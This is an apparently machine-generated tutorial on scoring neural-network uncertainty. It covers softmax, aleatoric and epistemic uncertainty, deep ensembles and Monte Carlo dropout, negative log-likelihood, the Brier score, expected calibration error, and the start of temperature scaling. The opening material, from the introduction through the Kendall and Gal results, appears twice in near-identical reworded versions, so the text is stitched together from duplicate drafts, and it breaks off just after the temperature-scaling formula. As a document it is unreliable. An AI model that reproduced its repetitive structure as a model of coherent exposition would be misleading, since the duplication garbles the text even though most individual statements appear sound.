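# Scoring Neural Network Uncertainty with Negative Log-Likelihood, Variation Ratio and Mutual Information

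## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that assigns a number to how far a model's prediction can be trusted. A doctor who uses a neural network to help read scans wants to know whether a particular diagnosis is solid or close to a guess. She can't tell this from the network's average accuracy over past patients. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same point about medical tests in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writing that a patient cares much more about how reliable the result is in her own case than about how reliable the test is on average.

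Three measures are common in this field. Negative log-likelihood scores the probabilities a network gave against what happened. The variation ratio measures how often several predictions for the same input disagree. Mutual information is meant to separate what the network has not learned from what nobody could have predicted. All three are calculated from probabilities, so it helps to know first where a network's probabilities come from.

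### From an input to probabilities

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits, or "tumour" and "no tumour". The input (the pixel values of an image, say) passes through layers of arithmetic. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, determine what that arithmetic does. Out of the last layer comes one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

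$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2} + \dots + e^{f_C}}$$

Here $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 2.94 gives the higher class a probability of 0.95, and a gap of zero gives each class 0.5.

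Training adjusts a network's weights so that it gives more probability to the correct labels of the training examples. In the lecture slides *Bayesian Deep Learning*, Gal (2019) considers an input that appears in the training data with label 0 half the time and label 1 the other half. The best prediction is then 0.5 for each label, and a network that makes it has correctly learned that the two labels are equally likely for that input.

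An output of 0.5 can also come from an input that resembles nothing in the training data. The logits then depend on how the fitted weights happen to extrapolate, and the softmax still turns them into probabilities, which might just as well be 0.9 as 0.5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman present two predictions by EfficientNet, an image classifier from 2019, as cases of a network failing while very confident. It gave "typewriter keyboard" 83.14% on one photograph and "stone wall" 87.63% on another.

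### A fair coin or no idea

Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare guessing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give 50/50 odds in both cases. They could settle the question about the word in a few seconds with a dictionary, but the coin toss would stay uncertain whatever they looked up.

The uncertainty about the coin is *aleatoric*, which means it comes from noise in the outcome and would remain even if we knew the true probabilities. The uncertainty about the word is *epistemic*, which means it comes from not knowing the true probabilities, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Gal notes that the names come from the Latin *aleator*, a dice player, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

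Most real predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, because she has seen hundreds of days like this one. She can also estimate a 20% chance from almost no data and have little confidence in that estimate. (Hüllermeier and Waegeman take this example from Kull and Flach.) The 20% alone doesn't show how confident she is in it, and a softmax output has the same limitation.

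The kind of uncertainty doesn't always matter. If someone has to bet now and can't gather more information, 50/50 odds call for the same bet whichever kind of uncertainty is behind them, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this. The distinction matters when there are other options. A system might hand the case to a person, or it might use active learning, which means paying for more labelled examples of the kind it is unsure about. Those labels would waste money if the outcome is random, like a coin toss, because more examples wouldn't make it easier to predict.

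### Where the distinction came from

Engineers separated the two kinds of uncertainty in risk analyses of nuclear waste, earthquakes and structural reliability long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* (Helton, Martell and Tierney, 2000) describes how analysts did this for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository for nuclear waste. They treated the random disruptions that might hit the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years separately from their own uncertainty about many of the inputs to their calculation.

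Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than textbooks suggest. A National Academies panel on seismic hazard thought that separating them rigorously takes far more effort and expertise than most hazard studies have, and it asked whether the classification is even "unique and clear". With wind loads on a building, for example, the wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the model of the randomness is therefore itself incomplete knowledge, which improves with more records.

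Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gave a pragmatic definition that many later authors cite. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The distinction therefore depends on the modeller's situation rather than on nature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example from classification, in which two classes that overlap too much to separate using one feature can become fully separable when a second is measured. The noise is irreducible only while the inputs stay the same. This is the usual account, though researchers still dispute whether aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are defined precisely enough to measure.

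Machine-learning researchers were using the distinction by 2014, when Senge and colleagues applied it to medical decisions. In deep learning, the usual reference is Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). It opens with the first fatal crash involving an assisted-driving system, in May 2016, when the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal argue that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that prediction.

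Kendall and Gal's main imaging case is the segmentation of road scenes. The network assigns every pixel of a street photograph to one of 11 classes, such as road or footpath, and the researchers draw a separate map for each kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. That makes sense, because a pixel on the border between a car and the road contains some of both, and more photographs from the same camera would not sharpen it. A better camera would, and Kendall and Gal say on the poster for the paper that higher sensor precision can explain aleatoric uncertainty away. Epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one photograph the network failed to segment the footpath, and epistemic uncertainty was high there while aleatoric uncertainty was not.

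Kendall and Gal also checked whether the two quantities behave as their definitions require. They trained the road-scene network on a quarter of the images, then on half, then on all 367. Epistemic uncertainty, measured as the variance of the logits in thousandths, fell from 1.96 to 1.66 to 1.36. Aleatoric uncertainty, measured as an entropy, showed no trend, with values of 0.106, 0.156 and 0.111. When they gave the network trained on all 367 images photographs of indoor rooms, its epistemic uncertainty rose to 11.8.

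The aleatoric figure also rose on the indoor photographs, from 0.111 to 0.264, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. The claim held up better in a second experiment, where the network estimated distances and the aleatoric figure was 0.485 on familiar scenes and 0.461 on unfamiliar ones. I think the evidence gives good support to the idea that more data shrinks the epistemic part, and weaker support to the idea that a network's estimates separate the two parts cleanly.

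## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that assigns a model's prediction a number for how much to trust it. A doctor who reads scans with the help of a neural network wants to know whether a particular diagnosis is solid or close to a guess. She can't tell this from the network's average accuracy on past patients. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point about medical tests, where a patient cares much more about how reliable the result is in her own case than about how reliable the test is on average.

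Three measures are very common in this field. Negative log-likelihood scores a network's predicted probabilities against the actual outcomes. The variation ratio measures how often several predictions for the same input disagree. Mutual information is meant to separate what the network has not learned from what nobody could have predicted. All three are calculated from probabilities, so it helps to know first where a network's probabilities come from.

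### From an input to probabilities

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits, or "tumour" and "no tumour". The input (the pixel values of an image, say) passes through layers of arithmetic. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, determine what that arithmetic does. Out of the last layer comes one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

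$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2} + \dots + e^{f_C}}$$

Here $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result. With two classes, a gap of 2.94 gives the higher class a probability of 0.95, and a gap of zero gives each class 0.5.

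Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights so that the correct labels get more probability. *Bayesian Deep Learning* (Gal, 2019), a set of lecture slides, describes what happens when the same input appears in the training data with both labels, 0 and 1. If the two labels are equally common, the best the network can do is give each a probability of 0.5. In that case 0.5 is a good answer, because both labels are equally likely for that input.

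An output of 0.5 can also come from an input that resembles nothing in the training data. The logits then depend on how the fitted weights happen to extrapolate, and the softmax turns them into probabilities that could as easily be 0.9 as 0.5. As an example of networks failing while very confident, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs classified by EfficientNet, an image classifier from 2019, which assigned 83.14% to "typewriter keyboard" on one and 87.63% to "stone wall" on the other.

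### A fair coin or no idea

Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare guessing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give 50/50 odds in both cases. They could remove their uncertainty about the word by checking a dictionary, but no book would help them predict the coin toss.

The uncertainty about the coin is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from noise in the outcome and would remain even if one knew the true probabilities exactly. The uncertainty about the word is *epistemic*. It comes from not knowing the true probabilities, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Gal notes that the names come from the Latin *aleator*, a dice player, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

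Most real predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, perhaps because she has seen hundreds of similar days. She can also estimate a 20% chance from almost no data and have little confidence in that figure. This example comes from Kull and Flach, as cited by Hüllermeier and Waegeman. The 20% alone doesn't show her lack of confidence in it, and a softmax output has the same limitation.

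The kind of uncertainty doesn't always matter. If someone has to bet now and can't gather more information, a 50/50 chance is the same bet whichever kind is behind it, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue along these lines. The distinction matters when there are other options. A system might hand the case to a person, or its builders might pay for more labelled examples of the kind it handles badly, which is called active learning. Paying for labels wastes money if the outcomes are as random as coin tosses, because more examples won't make them easier to predict.

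### Where the distinction came from

Engineers were separating the two kinds of uncertainty in risk analyses of nuclear waste, earthquakes and structural reliability long before the idea caught on in deep learning. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* (Helton, Martell and Tierney, 2000) describes how analysts did this for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American nuclear waste repository. They treated the random disruptions that might hit the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years separately from their own lack of knowledge about many of the inputs to the calculation.

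Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than textbooks suggest. A National Academies panel on seismic hazard thought that separating them rigorously takes far more effort and expertise than most hazard studies involve, and it asked whether the classification is even "unique and clear". Wind loads on a building, for example, are random, but engineers estimate their statistics from historical records. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model of the randomness is therefore itself incomplete knowledge, and that it improves with more records.

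Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, pragmatically define an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The distinction therefore depends on the modeller's situation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example for a classifier, in which two classes overlap when only one feature of each object is measured but separate completely when a second is added. The noise is irreducible only while the inputs stay the same. This is the view usually taught, though researchers still dispute whether the two kinds of uncertainty are defined precisely enough to measure.

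In 2014, Senge and colleagues used the distinction in machine learning for medical decisions. The standard reference in deep learning is *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). It opens with the first death involving an assisted-driving system, a crash in May 2016 in which the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal argue that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that prediction.

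Kendall and Gal's main imaging case is road scene segmentation, in which the network assigns every pixel of a street photograph to one of 11 classes. They draw a separate map for each kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. This makes sense because a pixel on the border between a car and the road contains some of both, and more photographs from the same camera would not sharpen it. A better camera would, and they write on the paper's poster that greater sensor precision can explain away aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one photograph the network failed to segment the footpath, and epistemic uncertainty rose there while aleatoric uncertainty did not.

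Kendall and Gal also checked whether the two quantities behave as the definitions require. They trained the road-scene network on a quarter, then half, then all of the 367 images. Epistemic uncertainty, measured as the variance of the logits in thousandths, fell from 1.96 to 1.66 to 1.36. Aleatoric uncertainty, measured as entropy, was 0.106, 0.156 and 0.111, with no trend. When they gave the fully trained network photographs of indoor rooms, epistemic uncertainty rose to 11.8.

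The aleatoric figure also rose on the indoor photographs, from 0.111 to 0.264, which counts against the paper's claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. The claim held up better in a second experiment, where the network estimated distances and the aleatoric figure was 0.485 on familiar scenes and 0.461 on unfamiliar ones. These results are good evidence that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but weaker evidence that a network's epistemic and aleatoric estimates are independent of each other.

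### Several networks instead of one

Representing epistemic uncertainty takes more than one list of probabilities. It takes a *second-order distribution*, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions. With two classes, each prediction is a number between 0 and 1, the probability of class 1, and a second-order distribution spreads weight over those numbers. Two second-order distributions can have the same average of 0.5 but represent different situations. For the coin, all the weight sits at 0.5. For "kichwa", half the weight sits near 0 and half near 1, because one class is almost certain but which one is unknown.

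A single neural network puts all its probability on one hypothesis. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, observe that such a learner has zero epistemic uncertainty because it has no other hypothesis to compare with. That zero is an artefact of discarding the alternatives. The lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* explain that many different decision boundaries can fit the same training data and can give the same new point very different probabilities.

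Bayesian statistics has a standard way to keep the rest. One starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights before seeing any data. The training data $D$ turn it into a posterior, $p(w \mid D)$, which gives more weight to settings $w$ that explain the data well. Every setting of the weights yields its own class probabilities for an input $x$, so the posterior over weights carries over into a second-order distribution for that input. Averaging gives a single prediction:

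$$p(y = c \mid x, D) = \int p(y = c \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. The right-hand side approximates it by running the input through the network with $M$ different settings of the weights and averaging the resulting probabilities. Each of the $M$ networks is called a *member*, and the average is the *predictive distribution*. The $M$ separate sets of probabilities serve as a sample from the second-order distribution. Members usually come from one of three sources.

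The most straightforward method is a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks of the same kind, each trained from different random starting weights. The networks should mostly agree on inputs like the training data, because they were all trained to fit it, but they can differ elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. Shaker and Hüllermeier nonetheless interpret an ensemble as an approximate sample from the posterior, so the more its members differ, the broader the posterior. The obvious drawback is the extra computation, since five networks take five training runs.

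Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some of the network's units to zero on every pass, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally switched off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times. Each pass zeroes a different random set of units, so it amounts to running a slightly different network, which serves as another member of the ensemble.

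Gal's thesis chapter *Uncertainty Quality* illustrates uncertainty with a network trained to classify handwritten digits. The network was given 12 images of a 1, each rotated a little further than the last, with 100 dropout passes per image. The predicted classes were 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7. The network was confident about the upright digit. For the images in the middle, the softmax outputs were spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have returned a confident "5" by chance. The chapter concludes that a sensible system would refer such an image to a person for labelling.

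Kendall and Gal used 50 passes per image and report that this often made prediction 50 times slower for networks with dropout throughout.

The remaining way to get members is to approximate the posterior explicitly and draw weights from the approximation. In the Laplace approximation, for example, one trains a single network as usual and centers a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, on its final weights. The curvature of the training loss at that point sets the Gaussian's width, which is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights makes the fit much worse and wide in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, where the loss is summed over the data and includes a term for the prior. Each draw from the Gaussian is a full set of weights and therefore gives one member.

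Variational inference, the version in Gal's slides, also uses a Gaussian but fits its centre and width during training to bring it as close as possible to the true posterior. This takes at least two numbers per weight where an ordinary network needs one, so someone whose network already fills the graphics card's memory would have to halve its size.

Dropout appeals to Bayesians partly because it avoids this. Kendall and Gal treat it as a form of variational inference, with the random zeros serving as the draws. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors object, in a passage that Shaker and Hüllermeier quote, that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas people often pick the dropout rate without consulting the data. In that case, they say, it is more plausible to think of dropout as an ensemble. Both interpretations lead to the same calculations on the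 members, but the choice between them affects how far one can justify calling the members' spread a measure of ignorance. Members from any of the three sources can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Entropy

It is useful to have one number for how spread out a set of probabilities is. The usual choice is entropy, from information theory:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

People often call $-\log p_c$ surprise because it is large when an unlikely outcome occurs and zero when a certain one does. Entropy is the average surprise to expect if the probabilities are right. A class with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy.

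For two classes with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the terms are 0.95 × 0.051 and 0.05 × 2.996, and the entropy is 0.199. At 0.5 and 0.5 the entropy is log 2, or 0.693, the maximum for two classes. With $C$ classes the maximum is log $C$. These values use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Shaker and Hüllermeier use base 2, which gives 0.286 bits and 1 bit for the same two cases.

The entropy of a single set of probabilities is 0.693 for both the coin and the Swahili word, because both are 50/50. To tell them apart, we have to look at the predictions of the individual ensemble members.

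### Five members and four inputs

Suppose five members, from any of the sources above, each give a probability of class 1 for four inputs. Class 0 gets the remainder.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B (noisy, agreed) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C (conflict) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
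| D (near the boundary) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.504 |

Input A is the easy case. Input B is like the coin, but slightly bent, because every member gives the same nearly even odds. Input C is closer to the "kichwa" example, because each member is confident, but three predict one answer and two predict the other.

B and C are hard to tell apart from the last column alone, where their values are 0.55 and 0.59. If anything, C looks like the safer prediction. Anyone who averages the members' predictions and discards the individual ones can no longer tell a noisy input from one that the members have not learned to handle.

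On input D, the five members' preferred classes split three to two, just as they do on input C. But the members' probabilities differ only between 0.52 and 0.48, so their predictions are the same for nearly any practical purpose.

The example uses only five members so that the calculations are easy to do by hand; the experiments above used 50 and 100 passes. The table also doesn't show the correct classes. All five members give class 1 a probability of 0.95 on input A, but the correct class could still be 0.

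## How does negative log-likelihood score a network against known outcomes?

For each test case, negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the probability that the network gave to the correct class and computes minus the logarithm. This is the surprise from the entropy formula, applied to what actually happened. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

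The name comes from statistics, where the likelihood of a set of labels is the product of the probabilities that the model gave them. If class 1 is correct on inputs A, B and C of the five-member example, the likelihood is 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.59, or 0.308. With ten thousand test cases the product would be too small for a computer to store, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The minus sign makes the sum a penalty, so lower is better. NLL is also called log loss or cross-entropy, and most classifiers minimise it during training.

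Test labels have to come from held-out examples, which the network did not train on. A large network can memorise its training labels and give each one a probability close to 1, so its NLL on the training data can be close to zero even if it does badly on new inputs.

These are the scores for the four inputs, calculated from the members' averaged probabilities:

| Input | Mean probability of class 1 | NLL if class 1 is correct | NLL if class 0 is correct |
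|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.996 |
| B (noisy, agreed) | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.799 |
| C (conflict) | 0.59 | 0.528 | 0.892 |
| D (near the boundary) | 0.504 | 0.685 | 0.701 |

Input A can get either the best or the worst score in the table, depending on which class is correct. One wrong prediction at 0.95 adds as much to the total penalty as 58 correct ones at the same probability. On input D, the score is close to log 2, or 0.693, whichever class is correct. The penalty has no upper limit, and a single probability of zero for a correct class makes the NLL of the whole test set infinite. The calculation uses only the averages in the second column, so the score does not reflect whether the members agreed.

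### Why the true probabilities score best

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". They cite Good (1952) for the logarithmic score, which is NLL for a single case.

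With NLL, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.611. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.765 and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.693. To see why this holds in general, write $p^*$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the forecast. Class $c$ occurs with probability $p^*_c$ and then costs $-\log q_c$, so the expected NLL is

$$-\sum_c p^*_c \log q_c \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_c p^*_c \log p^*_c}_{H(p^*)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c p^*_c \log \frac{p^*_c}{q_c}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| q)}$$

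The right-hand side adds and subtracts $\sum_c p^*_c \log p^*_c$. $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true probabilities, which the forecaster can't change. $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true probabilities.

It remains to show that the divergence is never negative. For any positive number $t$, $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Setting $t = q_c / p^*_c$ and summing over the classes that can occur gives

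$$-\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| q) = \sum_c p^*_c \log \frac{q_c}{p^*_c} \;\le\; \sum_c p^*_c \left(\frac{q_c}{p^*_c} - 1\right) = \sum_c q_c - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

Equality holds only when $q_c = p^*_c$ for every class, so NLL is strictly proper. In the rain example, the forecast of 0.9 has an expected NLL of 0.765, the sum of 0.611 from entropy and 0.154 from divergence. The divergence is the forecaster's *regret*, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

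Entropy therefore sets a floor on NLL that depends on the data. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the floor is 0.693, and a network that scores 0.70 is almost perfect. If one class has a probability of 0.95 on every input, the floor is 0.199, and a network that scores 0.30 has a regret of about 0.10. The second network has a lower NLL even though its probabilities are worse, so NLLs from different datasets can't be compared.

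The number of classes also affects NLL, because guessing evenly among $C$ classes gives a score of $\log C$, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. *h-calibration* (2025) lists an NLL of 0.358 on CIFAR-10 and 1.694 on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-110, an image classifier with 110 layers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small photographs, with ten and a hundred classes respectively. The two scores alone don't show on which collection the network came closer to the true probabilities. On real data the best possible score is unknown, so NLL can rank two networks on the same test set without showing how far either is from that score.

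### Average first, then take the logarithm

If class 1 is correct for input C, we can average the ensemble members' probabilities to get 0.59 and take the negative logarithm, which gives an NLL of 0.528. We can also score each member separately and average the scores. Three members score 0.051 and two score 2.996, so the mean is 1.229.

The correct figure for the ensemble is 0.528, because its prediction is the averaged distribution. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) also scores the average of the members' probabilities. The 1.229 is the expected score from picking one member at random and using its prediction. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.293 for class 1 and 0.162 for class 0. These don't add up to one, so they don't form a probability distribution.

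Averaging the members' probabilities before taking the log never gives a higher NLL than averaging the members' scores, because $-\log$ curves upward. The two results are equal on inputs A and B, where the members agree, and nearly equal on D (0.685 and 0.686). This inequality therefore guarantees part of the advantage ensembles have in NLL. An ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it does on input C, where three members scored 0.051.

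### Calibration and refinement

The split into entropy and divergence uses the true probabilities for each input, which are unknown. A similar split works with observable frequencies. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a network is calibrated, events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time.

Suppose a network makes 100 forecasts of 0.9 and 80 of them come true. The 80 hits cost 0.105 each and the 20 misses cost 2.303 each, for an average of 0.545. Putting the observed frequency of 0.8 in place of the true probability gives

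$$0.545 = 0.500 + 0.044$$

up to rounding. The 0.500 is the entropy of an 80/20 outcome, and the 0.044 is the divergence between 0.8 and 0.9. A network that said 0.8 every time would have scored 0.500, so the 0.044 is the price of overconfidence.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, write the general version as follows, crediting it to Bröcker. Let $f(X)$ be the network's forecast for input $X$, and let $F$ be the class frequencies among all inputs that get the same forecast. Then

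$$\text{expected NLL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(F \,\|\, f(X))\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(F)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Refinement error is low when the forecasts sort the cases well. A better network might divide the same 100 cases into 50 where it forecasts 0.96, of which 48 come true, and 50 where it forecasts 0.64, of which 32 come true. If both networks always predicted the event, they would have the same hits and misses. The better network is perfectly calibrated, and its NLL is 0.411, compared with the 0.500 that the other network could reach with perfect calibration. The remaining 0.411 includes real noise and any further differences between cases that get the same forecast.

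A forecaster can also be calibrated by ignoring the input. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day has zero calibration error but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Its NLL is 0.611, all of it refinement error. More generally, *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes that a model can be calibrated and still be far from the true classifier.

### The Brier score and expected calibration error

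For a two-class problem, the Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of class 1 and $y$ is 1 or 0. (Some papers sum over both classes, which doubles the score.) The 100 forecasts of 0.9 score 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from the spread of the outcomes and 0.01 from the squared gap between 0.9 and 0.8. Like NLL, the Brier score is strictly proper and splits into refinement and calibration.

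NLL and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 to an event that doesn't happen, the NLL is 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9. The Brier score is 0.81, 0.98 or 0.998, so it hardly distinguishes very confident errors from extremely confident ones.

NLL and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently. Suppose 98 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who always says 0.9999 has a Brier score of 0.020 and an NLL of 0.184, while one who always says 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.026 and an NLL of 0.149. Lower is better for both, so the first forecaster does better on the Brier score and the second on NLL. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can unavoidably disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, so people should choose a rule that suits the application. NLL makes sense where near-certainty in a wrong answer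 would be disastrous. Ashukha and colleagues found that the two scores were highly correlated across many image classifiers, so such reversals may be fairly rare there.

Expected calibration error (ECE) leaves refinement out. It compares a network's confidence, which is the probability of its top class, with how often the top class is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort the test cases into $K$ bins by confidence and compute

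$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k \right|$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cases in bin $k$. The 100 forecasts of 0.9 have an ECE of |0.80 − 0.90|, or 0.10. That is easier to read than an NLL, which helps explain why the measure is popular.

However, the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a network makes 50 forecasts of 0.81, of which 45 come true, and another 50 of 0.89, of which 40 come true. With a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.09. Very narrow bins can instead overstate the error, because they contain few cases. The accuracy of five forecasts of 0.9 can be no closer to 0.9 than 0.8 or 1.0, so even a perfectly calibrated network shows a gap of at least 0.1 in that bin. Ashukha and colleagues note that the resulting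 bias can differ between models, which makes ECEs hard to compare across models. They tried a variant with adaptive bins, but its ranking of methods changed with the number of bins and with another setting.

ECE also isn't a proper scoring rule, and Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show how easy it is to exploit. They took a widely used image classifier and the ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 classes. On 10,000 of the images they measured its accuracy. Then they replaced its confidence on every other image with that one number, about 0.85, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. They compared this trick with three standard ways of recalibrating a network on 40,000 test images:

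| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Same confidence everywhere | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The trick has by far the best ECE and keeps the accuracy, but it discards all information about which images are difficult. Its NLL of 1.447 is more than twice that of the original network. About 1.31 of this comes from the 15% of images that the network gets wrong, where the correct class receives a probability of only about 0.00015. Distributing the remaining probability differently would have lowered the NLL, but the trick's Brier score was also the worst in the table. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers on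 calibration report only accuracy and ECE (or something similar), and these measures could not have exposed the trick. They recommend always reporting a proper score as well.

The infinite values come from predicted probabilities of zero. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function to those frequencies. Both can give an image's true class a probability of exactly zero, and a single such image makes the whole score infinite.

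### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that large image classifiers were badly overconfident. ResNet-110 had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, while LeNet, a much smaller design from 1998, had 4.85%. They also tracked a 110-layer network and found that late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% but its test NLL got worse. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training NLL by becoming more confident. It is then just as confident on test images, where it is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

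Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c / T}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j / T}}$$

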